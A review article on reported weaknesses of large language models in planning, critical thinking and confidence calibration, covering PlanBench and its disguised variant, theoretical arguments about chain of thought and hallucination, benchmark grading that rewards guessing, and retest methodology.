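# Planning, critical thinking and confidence calibration in large language models: reported weaknesses and later retests

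## The three reported weaknesses and how a retest works

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers reported that these models could not plan reliably, that they missed their own errors and accepted false premises, and that they expressed more confidence in their answers than their accuracy justified. Developers have since replaced the tested models several times. Retests can show whether newer models have the same weaknesses, but interpreting them requires knowing what each original test measured and what counts as repeating it.

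### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training the model on a very large body of writing. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the line "What is the capital of France?", it might answer, or it might add four more quiz questions, because both continuations occur in its training text.

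Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model, such as GPT-4, by training it further, often on human ratings of its answers, until it follows requests and holds a conversation. A reasoning model is also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that reach a good result. It learns to write out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 followed in 2025. The two types overlap a little, because an instruction-tuned model will also write some working if the user asks for it. But most early reports of weakness concern models that were not trained to write long working.

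### Planning

In these tests, planning means finding a sequence of allowed actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For example, a red block might sit on a blue block, with a yellow block alone beside them on a table. The goal is to put the blue block on the yellow one, using a hand that can hold one block at a time.

The state is the list of facts that hold at a given moment: red is on blue, blue and yellow are on the table, the hand is empty. An action changes some of those facts. It also has preconditions, which are facts that must already hold before the action can happen. This plan reaches the goal:

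| Action | Preconditions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lift red off blue | Hand empty, red on blue, nothing on red | Hand holds red, nothing on blue |
| Put red on the table | Hand holds red | Red on the table, hand empty |
| Pick up blue | Hand empty, blue on the table, nothing on blue | Hand holds blue |
| Place blue on yellow | Hand holds blue, nothing on yellow | Blue on yellow, hand empty |

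A plan that starts with "pick up the blue block" fails at the first step because the red block is still on top of it, even though the plan sounds sensible. Formally, each action *a* has a set of preconditions, a set add(*a*) of facts it makes true and a set del(*a*) of facts it makes false. If the preconditions hold in state *s*, the next state is (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*); otherwise, the plan is invalid. A program called a plan validator applies these rules to each action in turn and then checks whether the final state meets the goal, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks reasonable.

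Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) at Arizona State University published the first systematic report of the weakness, *PlanBench*, originally titled *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. They tested models on block problems of this sort instead of everyday tasks because a model can often produce a good plan for something like a birthday party by retrieving one, and then the test can't show whether it planned or remembered.

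### Critical thinking

Philosophers of education have long disagreed about how to define critical thinking, though perhaps less deeply than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* treats the competing definitions as versions of one idea, careful thinking directed to a goal. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Robert Ennis, whose *The Nature of Critical Thinking* (2011) defines it as "reasonable and reflective thinking focused on deciding what to believe or do". His 1962 definition, "the correct assessing of statements", was narrower, and course material from Oklahoma State University criticizes it for leaving out habits of mind.

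The other standard account is the Delphi report, named after a method for bringing a panel of experts to agreement. At the request of a committee of the American Philosophical Association, Peter Facione sent 46 specialists six rounds of written questions in 1988 and 1989. He circulated their replies without names so that reputations would not sway the panel. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) reports that the panel defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" and identified six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation.

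Tests of language models cover only a small part of critical thinking, and they are closer to Ennis's 1962 definition than to his later one. One skill they test is finding errors. Suppose an answer states that 17 boxes of 6 eggs hold 92 eggs, and that 8 more make 100. The second step follows from the first, but the first is wrong because 17 × 6 is 102. A test might ask a model to name the faulty step, or give the model its own answer to review. The Delphi panel classed this kind of checking as self-regulation, which it divided into self-examination and self-correction. One of the panel's assessment experts warned that it would be extremely hard to test on paper. It is easier to test with a language model, because the tester can feed the same answer back as often as needed.

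The other part is questioning premises. No year correctly answers "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" because he won only one, and a good reply points that out. Ennis lists the ability to identify presuppositions, which he describes as "required for a proposition to make sense", and the Delphi list includes checking whether an argument rests on false or doubtful presuppositions.

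A 61% majority of the panel held that critical thinking includes the disposition to use the skills, while 30% wanted the term to cover only the skills. The disagreement matters for these tests because a model might flag the false premise in the Einstein question when a user asks it to look for one, but otherwise invent a year. That model can think critically about the question by the minority's standard but falls short of the majority's, which a user given the invented year would probably prefer.

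In late 2022, Yu and colleagues tested question-answering models on a set of questions called CREPE and found that the models had trouble detecting false presuppositions. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

### Calibration

If a weather forecaster says "80% chance of rain" on a hundred days and it rains on about 80 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If it rains on 55, the forecaster is overconfident. A language model can be checked the same way, by collecting all the answers it gave with 80% confidence and counting how many are right. The confidence may be a number the model writes in its reply, called its stated confidence, or a probability it assigns to the tokens of the answer, and the two can differ.

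Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says "70%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't separate rainy days from dry ones.

In December 2020, Jiang and colleagues published one of the earliest reports on calibration in generative language models. They found that the probabilities three models of the time assigned to their answers were poorly calibrated. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that the base model was well calibrated on one exam-style test and that further training had made its calibration worse.

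### What a retest has to hold constant

A retest gives newer models the same test, or a harder one of the same kind. The rest of the set-up must stay the same for a higher score to show that models have improved.

A retest needs problems as difficult as the original ones. A three-block problem takes a handful of actions and a twenty-block problem can take dozens, so success on the small one does not overturn failure on the large one. The prompt, meaning the text that the model receives, should also match. The standard PlanBench prompt states the rules and shows a solved problem before the new one, so leaving out the solved problem changes the test. Allowing tools changes it more. A model that is allowed to run code can write a small search program to find the plan, which is a useful ability but not the one the original test measured.

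Length limits mostly hurt reasoning models, whose working can run to many thousands of tokens. If a limit cuts off the output before the answer, the scorer records a failure that isn't evidence about planning. Scoring rules can also determine whether the same output passes or fails. In one example from Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-4 solves a block problem in six actions where four would do. The plan passes because the test asks for a valid plan, but it would have failed a test that asked for the shortest.

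Using identical conditions in a retest is not always fair, though. A limit of a few hundred tokens was ample for a model that answered at once but would be far too small for one that works at length. It seems best to ask separately whether a newer model does better under the old conditions and whether the best current system can do the task at all. A retest can answer either question, provided the write-up makes clear which.

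### Contamination and changed conditions

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It raises scores, and it is a bigger worry for newer models because developers may have collected their training data after the test became public. Researchers also spread test questions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit by Balloccu and colleagues of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that about 4.7 million test items had reached the models under study within roughly a year. The usual defence is to generate new problems of the same difficulty. A program can do this in seconds for block puzzles, but the process is slow and expensive for questions that people write by hand.

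A retest under changed conditions can overstate or understate a model's progress. A newer model may appear to have learned to plan because it was given tools, and a reasoning model may appear to have learned nothing because its reasoning was switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research group Epoch AI found that scores also shift with seemingly trivial settings such as the wording of the prompt, the randomness in picking tokens and the testing software. The largest differences came from which company ran the model, even when the model was nominally the same.

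Small losses also compound. If nine settings each preserve 90% of what a system can do, and they act independently, the tester sees 0.9⁹ of it, or about 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor apply this reasoning to a test of repairing real software faults, where the score falls from 80.8% for a strong model with full support to an estimated 9.9% after nine downgrades. Their estimate is illustrative and weak as evidence, because only three of the nine steps are based on direct comparisons on that test, and each of those comparisons also involved a change of model. There is better evidence that papers often fail to report such settings. Among the papers on models with a reasoning mode that Gringras and Salahshoor could check in full, 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on.

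### Old models in new papers

A retest, or any new study, can also be out of date when it is published. Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that language-processing researchers were citing the failures of old systems as if they were failures of current ones. His main example was a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to a reading test called SQuAD. The best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same altered test, halving the error, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about deep learning in general.

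Bowman also drew ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model newer than summer 2019, and the median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. He granted that good analysis takes time and that researchers have reasons to stay with a model whose behaviour they know. But people deliberately repeat successes on each new generation of models and rarely do the same for failures, so a survey of the literature compares the strengths of current models with the weaknesses of models from several years ago.

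As a remedy, he proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was built to trick that model or one like it. The last item matters for retests because a model scores zero on a test made up only of questions it got wrong. A successor that makes different mistakes will score higher, even if it is no more able overall.

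More recent counts suggest that the lag he described has become routine. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, many of them medical, and measured the age of the newest model in each. The median age at publication was 246 days in 2023, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. Of the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did. Faster peer review would not fix much of this, because about four in five of the journal articles published after a successor's release were also submitted after it.

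The lag may come more from the choice of model than from the time that careful work takes. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the average lag in medical studies grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in mid-2026. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62% had tested a discontinued model family. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study, though there were only 22 of these trials.

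Age in days is a rough guide to a model's ability, so Gringras and Salahshoor compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. In the median paper, the model tested scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, slightly more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. The researchers had to guess the testing date for most papers; where authors stated it, the median gap was only 3.52 points. In papers from the first months of 2026, the best model tested was most often GPT-4o, followed by GPT-4, which dates from March 2023. Roughly half of all abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general.

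They found that papers with negative conclusions did not test models measurably further behind than papers with positive ones, which is evidence against the simplest version of Bowman's worry. A model's age is therefore no reason to dismiss a reported failure outright. Finding out whether the failure still holds requires running the test again, which few researchers do. Iacono (2026) audited 40 publications from mid-2025 to mid-2026 in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* and found 35 that included a model family with a newer version already on the market, but only three that had clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

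## Theoretical arguments that language models must fail, and the replies

Several researchers have offered theoretical arguments that, roughly, every language model must fail the old tests. If that were shown, nobody would need to rerun the tests. In most of these arguments, the conclusion follows from the premises, so the disagreement is about which models the premises describe.

### Fixed computation per token

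The best-known argument about planning comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher in the Arizona State group that built PlanBench. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. They use more computation on a longer text, but not on a harder question of the same length. Planning, however, can require search, which means trying a sequence of actions, reaching a dead end, backing up and trying another, and no one can say in advance how long that will take. Kambhampati therefore argues that a model that answers at once can't be searching, and that if its plan looks right, it must have produced the plan some other way.

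*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking a language model for a yes or no on whether a theorem follows from a set of statements. In first-order logic, a program can eventually confirm every true "yes", but it may run forever when the answer is "no". A language model writes its one-word reply just as quickly in either case, so it can't have worked the answer out in general.

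Kambhampati attributes the plans that language models produce to "approximate retrieval", an explanation he first gave in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM. On this account, the model rebuilds, word by word, something that resembles the plans in its training text, without storing or returning an exact copy. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes knowing what a plan involves from assembling steps that don't interfere with each other. A model's list of steps for a wedding can pass for a plan even if two of them conflict, because nobody carries out the list as written, so the conflict goes unnoticed.

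The premises about computation rule out search, but they do not establish the hypothesis that models retrieve instead, which needs its own evidence. Kambhampati's main evidence is that GPT-4's scores fell sharply when his group disguised the names in its planning problems, a change that does not affect an ordinary planning program. He grants that training a model on solved planning problems might raise its scores, but he would count that as retrieval too. High scores on familiar problems therefore can't count against the hypothesis. Disguised problems are a fairer test because the hypothesis predicts that models will fail on them.

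The premise about search is also weaker for block problems than for planning in general. A planner can solve any block problem without search by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, but PlanBench accepts any valid plan. A shortage of computation does not explain very well why a model would fail to find or follow such an easy method.

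### What written steps add

The main reply is that a model can write a chain of thought before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so each pass through the layers can build on the results of earlier ones. The fixed number of layers therefore limits the computation in each pass but not the total.

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly answer two kinds of school problem, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, for inputs of every length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, as most theorists believe. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and a transformer that answers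 directly can solve only problems in that class.

Feng and colleagues then constructed transformers that solve both tasks by writing out the working. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, and the network does not have to grow with the problem. Written working helps because the obstacle is that some steps need the results of others, not the total amount of arithmetic, and the model can write those results down. They also trained small transformers on these tasks and on two standard algorithm problems. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and handled longer inputs than they had seen in training.

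Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much the number of written steps matters. Their results, for an input of length *n*, are as follows:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can, such as tracking which of a few states a system is in |
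| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, the class called P |

Several of the limits rest on standard conjectures about complexity, and the constructions use a slightly idealised transformer. One problem in the study, deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, is close to planning. A transformer can't solve it by answering directly or with a logarithmic number of steps, but it can with a number of steps proportional to *n*². If each point is a state and each link an action, a path is a plan. However, a short planning problem can describe an enormous network. Twenty blocks, for example, can form a single tower in more than two billion billion orders, so a method that takes polynomial time in the size of the network may still take far too long.

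A transformer can imitate any computer program if its chain of thought has no length limit, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). In principle, this answers the theorem example, because a model could write out a search for a proof and take longer on harder theorems.

Early constructions of this kind could need on the order of *t*² tokens to run a program of *t* steps, because they imitated a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that has to move along a tape to reach each item in its memory. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) reduced this to about *t* times the square of log *t*. For a program of a million steps, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 400 million tokens instead of a trillion. Transformers can therefore run textbook algorithms, such as those for sorting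 a list or finding the shortest route through a network, with a token count that grows only a little faster than the number of steps.

Kambhampati's premise still applies in a modified form, because a limit on the number of tokens is also a limit on computation. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how many written steps various algorithmic problems require in one simplified type of transformer. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used a different simplification, in which only a fixed amount of information can flow into each new token. They proved that for three tasks, including the path problem and deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input.

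They also tested GPT-5.2 and found that the number of reasoning tokens it used grew roughly in line with the size of the input on all three tasks. Performance dropped substantially when they set the token budget too low. NP-hard problems face a more severe limit. Unless P = NP, which hardly any theorist expects, no reasoning chain of polynomial length can solve every case of such a problem. But that limit applies to every computer program, including the planners that Kambhampati recommends, and it does not determine how hard typical cases are.

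Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated the reply about written steps in a footnote, where they object that chain-of-thought prompts, or training on step-by-step data, change the nature of the original prompt or training. This is true, but it limits their argument to models that answer immediately. That includes most of the models researchers were testing when the argument appeared in early 2024, but not reasoning models, whose developers changed the training in this way.

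Another rejoinder is that the written steps are not real reasoning. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) describes chain of thought as "constrained imitation", in which the format leads the model to reproduce patterns of reasoning from its training text. But imitation can also be computation. A pupil who correctly imitates long division on new numbers gets the right quotient. The useful part of the objection is its testable prediction that models will fail on problems unlike those in training.

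The positive results prove that some setting of a transformer's parameters would carry out the computation. They do not prove that training finds that setting, or that a model trained on ordinary text and reinforcement learning will use its chain of thought for search when a problem needs it. The theory therefore removes a supposed barrier, but experiments are needed to find out what actual models do.

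### Compounding errors

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularised the argument that the longer a language model's answer gets, the more likely it is to go wrong. The argument assumes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, that the errors are independent, and that the answer can't recover from one. The chance that all *n* tokens are right is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

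The same formula applies to the steps of a plan. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets a model take about ten times as many steps before its chance of success drops to one half, from 69 steps at 99% accuracy to 693 at 99.9%. Even if we grant all its premises, the argument shows only that long tasks require very low error rates, not that their length has a permanent limit.

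*Faith and Fate* (2023) contains a more careful version. It considers a task that applies the same operation *n* times and then combines the results. Each application fails independently with probability ε, and faulty intermediate results still combine into the right answer with some probability *c*. The chance of a wrong final answer is then at least (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ), which rises towards 1 − *c* as *n* grows. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that failures are independent and does not prove that this holds for language models.

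Errors at different steps are sometimes well described as independent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined one kind of carrying error in long additions. It treated each difficult carry as having the same independent chance of error *p*, so that a sum with *n* such carries is correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula fitted the pattern of mistakes well for some models.

In other cases, errors cluster in certain problems, and the formula underestimates the success rate. For example, a model might make no errors on half of its problems and err on 2% of steps in the other half, for an average error rate of 1% per step. If each problem takes 100 steps, the model solves every problem in the first half and about 13% in the second, or 57% overall. The formula gives 37% when applied to the average error rate.

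Saying that errors are not independent is a weak reply by itself, because dependence can also make failure more likely. *Improved Autoregressive Modeling with Distribution Smoothing* (2021) raised the concern that, after one mistake, an image generator that builds a picture one value at a time is working from input unlike anything in its training, which makes more mistakes likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for the effect in text. The failure rate at step *t* is roughly *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the rate with no earlier errors and *c* is the influence of past errors. If *q* is 0.1% and *c* is 5%, the failure rate has passed 1% by step 50. These values are only an illustration, since the paper does not fit the formula to any model.

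A better reply is that a wrong step in a chain of thought does no harm if the model corrects it before giving the final answer. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of them. Its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%. A departure from the expected token also need not be an error, because there are several acceptable ways to word a sentence and often more than one valid next action in a plan.

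LeCun's argument depends on three quantities that researchers can't derive from theory: how often a model errs at each step, how those errors affect later steps, and how many errors it corrects. Researchers can measure the first fairly directly by giving models puzzles of increasing length. The third depends on whether a model can recognise its own mistakes.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

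One familiar reason to expect that a language model can correct its own answers is that, for many problems, checking a solution takes far less work than finding one. There are about 3.5 billion ways to colour a map of twenty countries with three colours, but checking that no neighbours match only means looking at each border once. Complexity theorists define NP as the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may be hard. A model that can't reliably solve a problem might still be able to check answers to it. It could then propose a solution, look for faults and revise until it finds none.

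Kambhampati's group denied that checking a plan is easier than producing one for language models. The comparison between checking and solving concerns the work that an algorithm has to do. If a model retrieves its plan instead of working it out, it presumably retrieves its criticism of the plan too, so the criticism depends on what the training text contains rather than on the complexity of the task. They argue that there is no reason to expect even relevant critiques from a model trained on correct solutions without examples of corrections. Such a critic approves some faulty plans and rejects some good ones.

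The second sort of error can make self-checking lower a score. A model may happen to produce a correct colouring, fail to recognise it, and replace it with a wrong one. The group reported this for GPT-4. It also concluded, more broadly, that models can't improve themselves by generating plans, criticising them and training on the ones that pass, because they are no better at judging plans than at generating them.

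Kambhampati attributes reports of successful self-correction to outside help. In some experiments, a simulator or another program checked the answers. In others, a person who knew the answer kept prompting until the model gave it, much as the horse Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by reading its questioner's reactions. He also argues that tasks such as improving an essay have no agreed test of correctness, so a useless critique can pass for a good one.

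The group's alternative is a loop called LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes a plan, a separate program such as a plan validator checks it, and the model uses the program's list of faults to try again. The loop outputs only plans that satisfy the validator's rules, however unreliable the model is, but it outputs nothing unless the model proposes a good plan. Somebody also has to write the validator, or at least check its rules, which is the hard part for many everyday tasks.

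The group's denial depends on its retrieval hypothesis. If a model can carry out a checking procedure step by step in its chain of thought, checking a plan should again be easier than generating one. In principle, checking does not even need a long chain. A model can test whether a precondition holds at some step by finding the last earlier action that changed that fact, and it can do all these look-ups in parallel. The results on fixed depth do not rule out a transformer doing this in one pass. When a model fails to check a block plan, the likely cause is therefore what it has learned. This supports Kambhampati's emphasis on training data, but it also means that different training could remove the failure. His condition about corrections also suggests that training could help, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model for catching its mistakes and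 so encourages the ability he said was missing.

### Why a calibrated base model produces falsehoods

Of the theoretical arguments, the one about false statements has the firmest mathematics and the narrowest scope. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a well-calibrated base model must sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, commonly called hallucinations, even if everything in its training text is true.

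Suppose, for example, that 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing takes this share as the probability that the next birthday statement would be about someone whose birthday has not yet appeared. A base model imitates its training text, so if it is calibrated, about 20% of the birthday statements it produces will also be about such people. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and nearly all of these statements will be false.

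Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to models that can reply "I don't know". They did so by comparing two jobs: producing true statements, and judging whether a given statement is true. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The judging test consists half of statements from the training distribution, all valid, and half of errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts it as accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. The theorem is:

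error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, while the statement makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misjudgement rate. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives that statement a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, so the rejected true statements have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|. A calibrated model must still give the right total probability to all the statements it rejects, so the remainder goes to false ones.

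For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, a second theorem shows that the error rate is at least the share of facts that appear once in the training data, minus some corrections that matter when the training set is small. If that share is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% with a billion training examples but only about 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues also showed that some calibrated algorithm gets close to the bound, so nobody can raise it by much.

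The word "must" in the 2023 title applies only to calibrated base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and the theorem does not cover it because it is badly calibrated in the sense of δ. Calibration in this sense concerns how often a model produces different kinds of text and has little to do with stated confidence, so a model that declines some questions could be badly calibrated and still attach accurate percentages to the answers it does give. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short summary of the 2025 paper, lists the inevitability of hallucinations among common misconceptions because models can abstain.

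*Innovation* (2026) objects that the original framework defines truth only by the source of the training text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if Wikipedia could not contain it. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors directly, but it treats all errors as equally bad, so a date that is off by a day counts the same as an entirely invented biography.

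The theorem about single appearances also doesn't cover some well-known errors. Models have often invented references, even though a paper's title usually appears many times in the training text because authors publicise their work. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors may occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. Their clearest example is counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got 1. Writing out the steps can fix this kind of error, but it can't supply a fact the model hasn't learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

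### Grading that rewards guessing

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", so the theorem can't explain why instruction-tuned and reasoning models still invent answers. Kalai and colleagues blame how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave a little.

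Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lose *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* expects

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points from answering. Now choose a threshold *t* and set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Answering pays above the threshold and abstaining pays below it.

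| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2. The table assumes the model's confidence is accurate. An overconfident model will answer when it should abstain, whatever the penalty.

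A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It adds a comparison of two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini was more accurate by this measure, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would score about −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

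They also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy; GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of one point, it raised every model's score; GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

This shows that accuracy tables put a cautious model at a disadvantage, but not that the disadvantage is why models guess. That would require evidence that developers gave up methods like this one because of their scores, or that changing only the grading rule in training produces a model that guesses less. The remedy also has a practical limit. The *Nature* version acknowledges that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may not do so in ordinary use. Even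 when told the penalty, the four models were not cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

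## Planning tests checked by a program: GPT-3 to o1

The theoretical arguments don't establish how actual models perform when asked for a plan, so Kambhampati's own group gave successive models the same 600 block problems between 2022 and 2025. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) has since overturned the general claim that language models can't plan, using newer models and problems from a planning competition. But the early studies established the method that later tests follow, and they include the first retest on a reasoning model.

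### How PlanBench sets and marks a problem

Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench around the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a format that researchers introduced in 1998 for describing problems to planning programs. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain lists the kinds of fact that can hold and the actions that change them. The problem lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. In PDDL, picking up a block looks roughly like this:

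```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (ontable ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
    (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (ontable ?x))))
```

Here `?x` stands for any block, "clear" means that nothing is on top of it, and "not" marks the facts that the action makes false.

Models usually received the problems in English. One program generated random problems in PDDL, and another turned them into English with a fixed sentence for each kind of fact. The model replied with one action per line. Software converted the reply back into PDDL and passed it to VAL, an existing plan validator. If the software couldn't find a plan in the reply, the attempt counted as a failure.

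The main problem set, Blocksworld, has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and their shortest solutions take between 2 and 16 actions. PlanBench also includes Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, and it has eight types of task in all. In one task that helps explain the planning failures, the model must describe the state that results from a given starting state and a list of allowed actions. GPT-4 did this correctly in only 191 of 600 cases. The task needs no search, so a lack of search can't be the only reason GPT-4 planned badly. A model also has to keep track of where the blocks are to plan well.

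### The same problems under misleading names

Blocksworld is a standard example in planning textbooks and papers, so even a valid plan might owe something to memory. The group therefore made a second version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic of every problem and changes the names. Picking up a block becomes an attack:

```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (province ?x) (planet ?x))
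  :effect (and (pain ?x)
    (not (harmony)) (not (province ?x)) (not (planet ?x))))
```

Suppose block b sits on block c and the goal is to have c on b. In the plain version, the plan is to unstack b from c, put b down, pick up c and stack it on b. In the obfuscated version, b "craves" c at the start, and the plan is to "feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b". A third version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits.

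Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues mention in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs really worked on any domain. A program that does so ignores what the names mean, so the original and disguised versions are the same problem to it. A language model that derived its plans purely from the stated rules would also score about the same on both. If its score falls on the disguised version, the names were helping it, perhaps because "pick up" and "on the table" resemble many passages in its training text.

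### Scores from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

In June 2022, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues based the title claim of *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* on tests of a single base model, GPT-3. The 2023 study added GPT-4 and the models between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) extended the results to September 2024 in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The table gives the percentage of the 600 problems for which each model produced a valid plan, using English prompts with one solved example or none. A dash means that the group reported no result.

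| Model | Plain, one example | Plain, no example | Mystery, one example | Mystery, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0 | – | 0 | – |
| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8 | – | 2.3 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3 | 35.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
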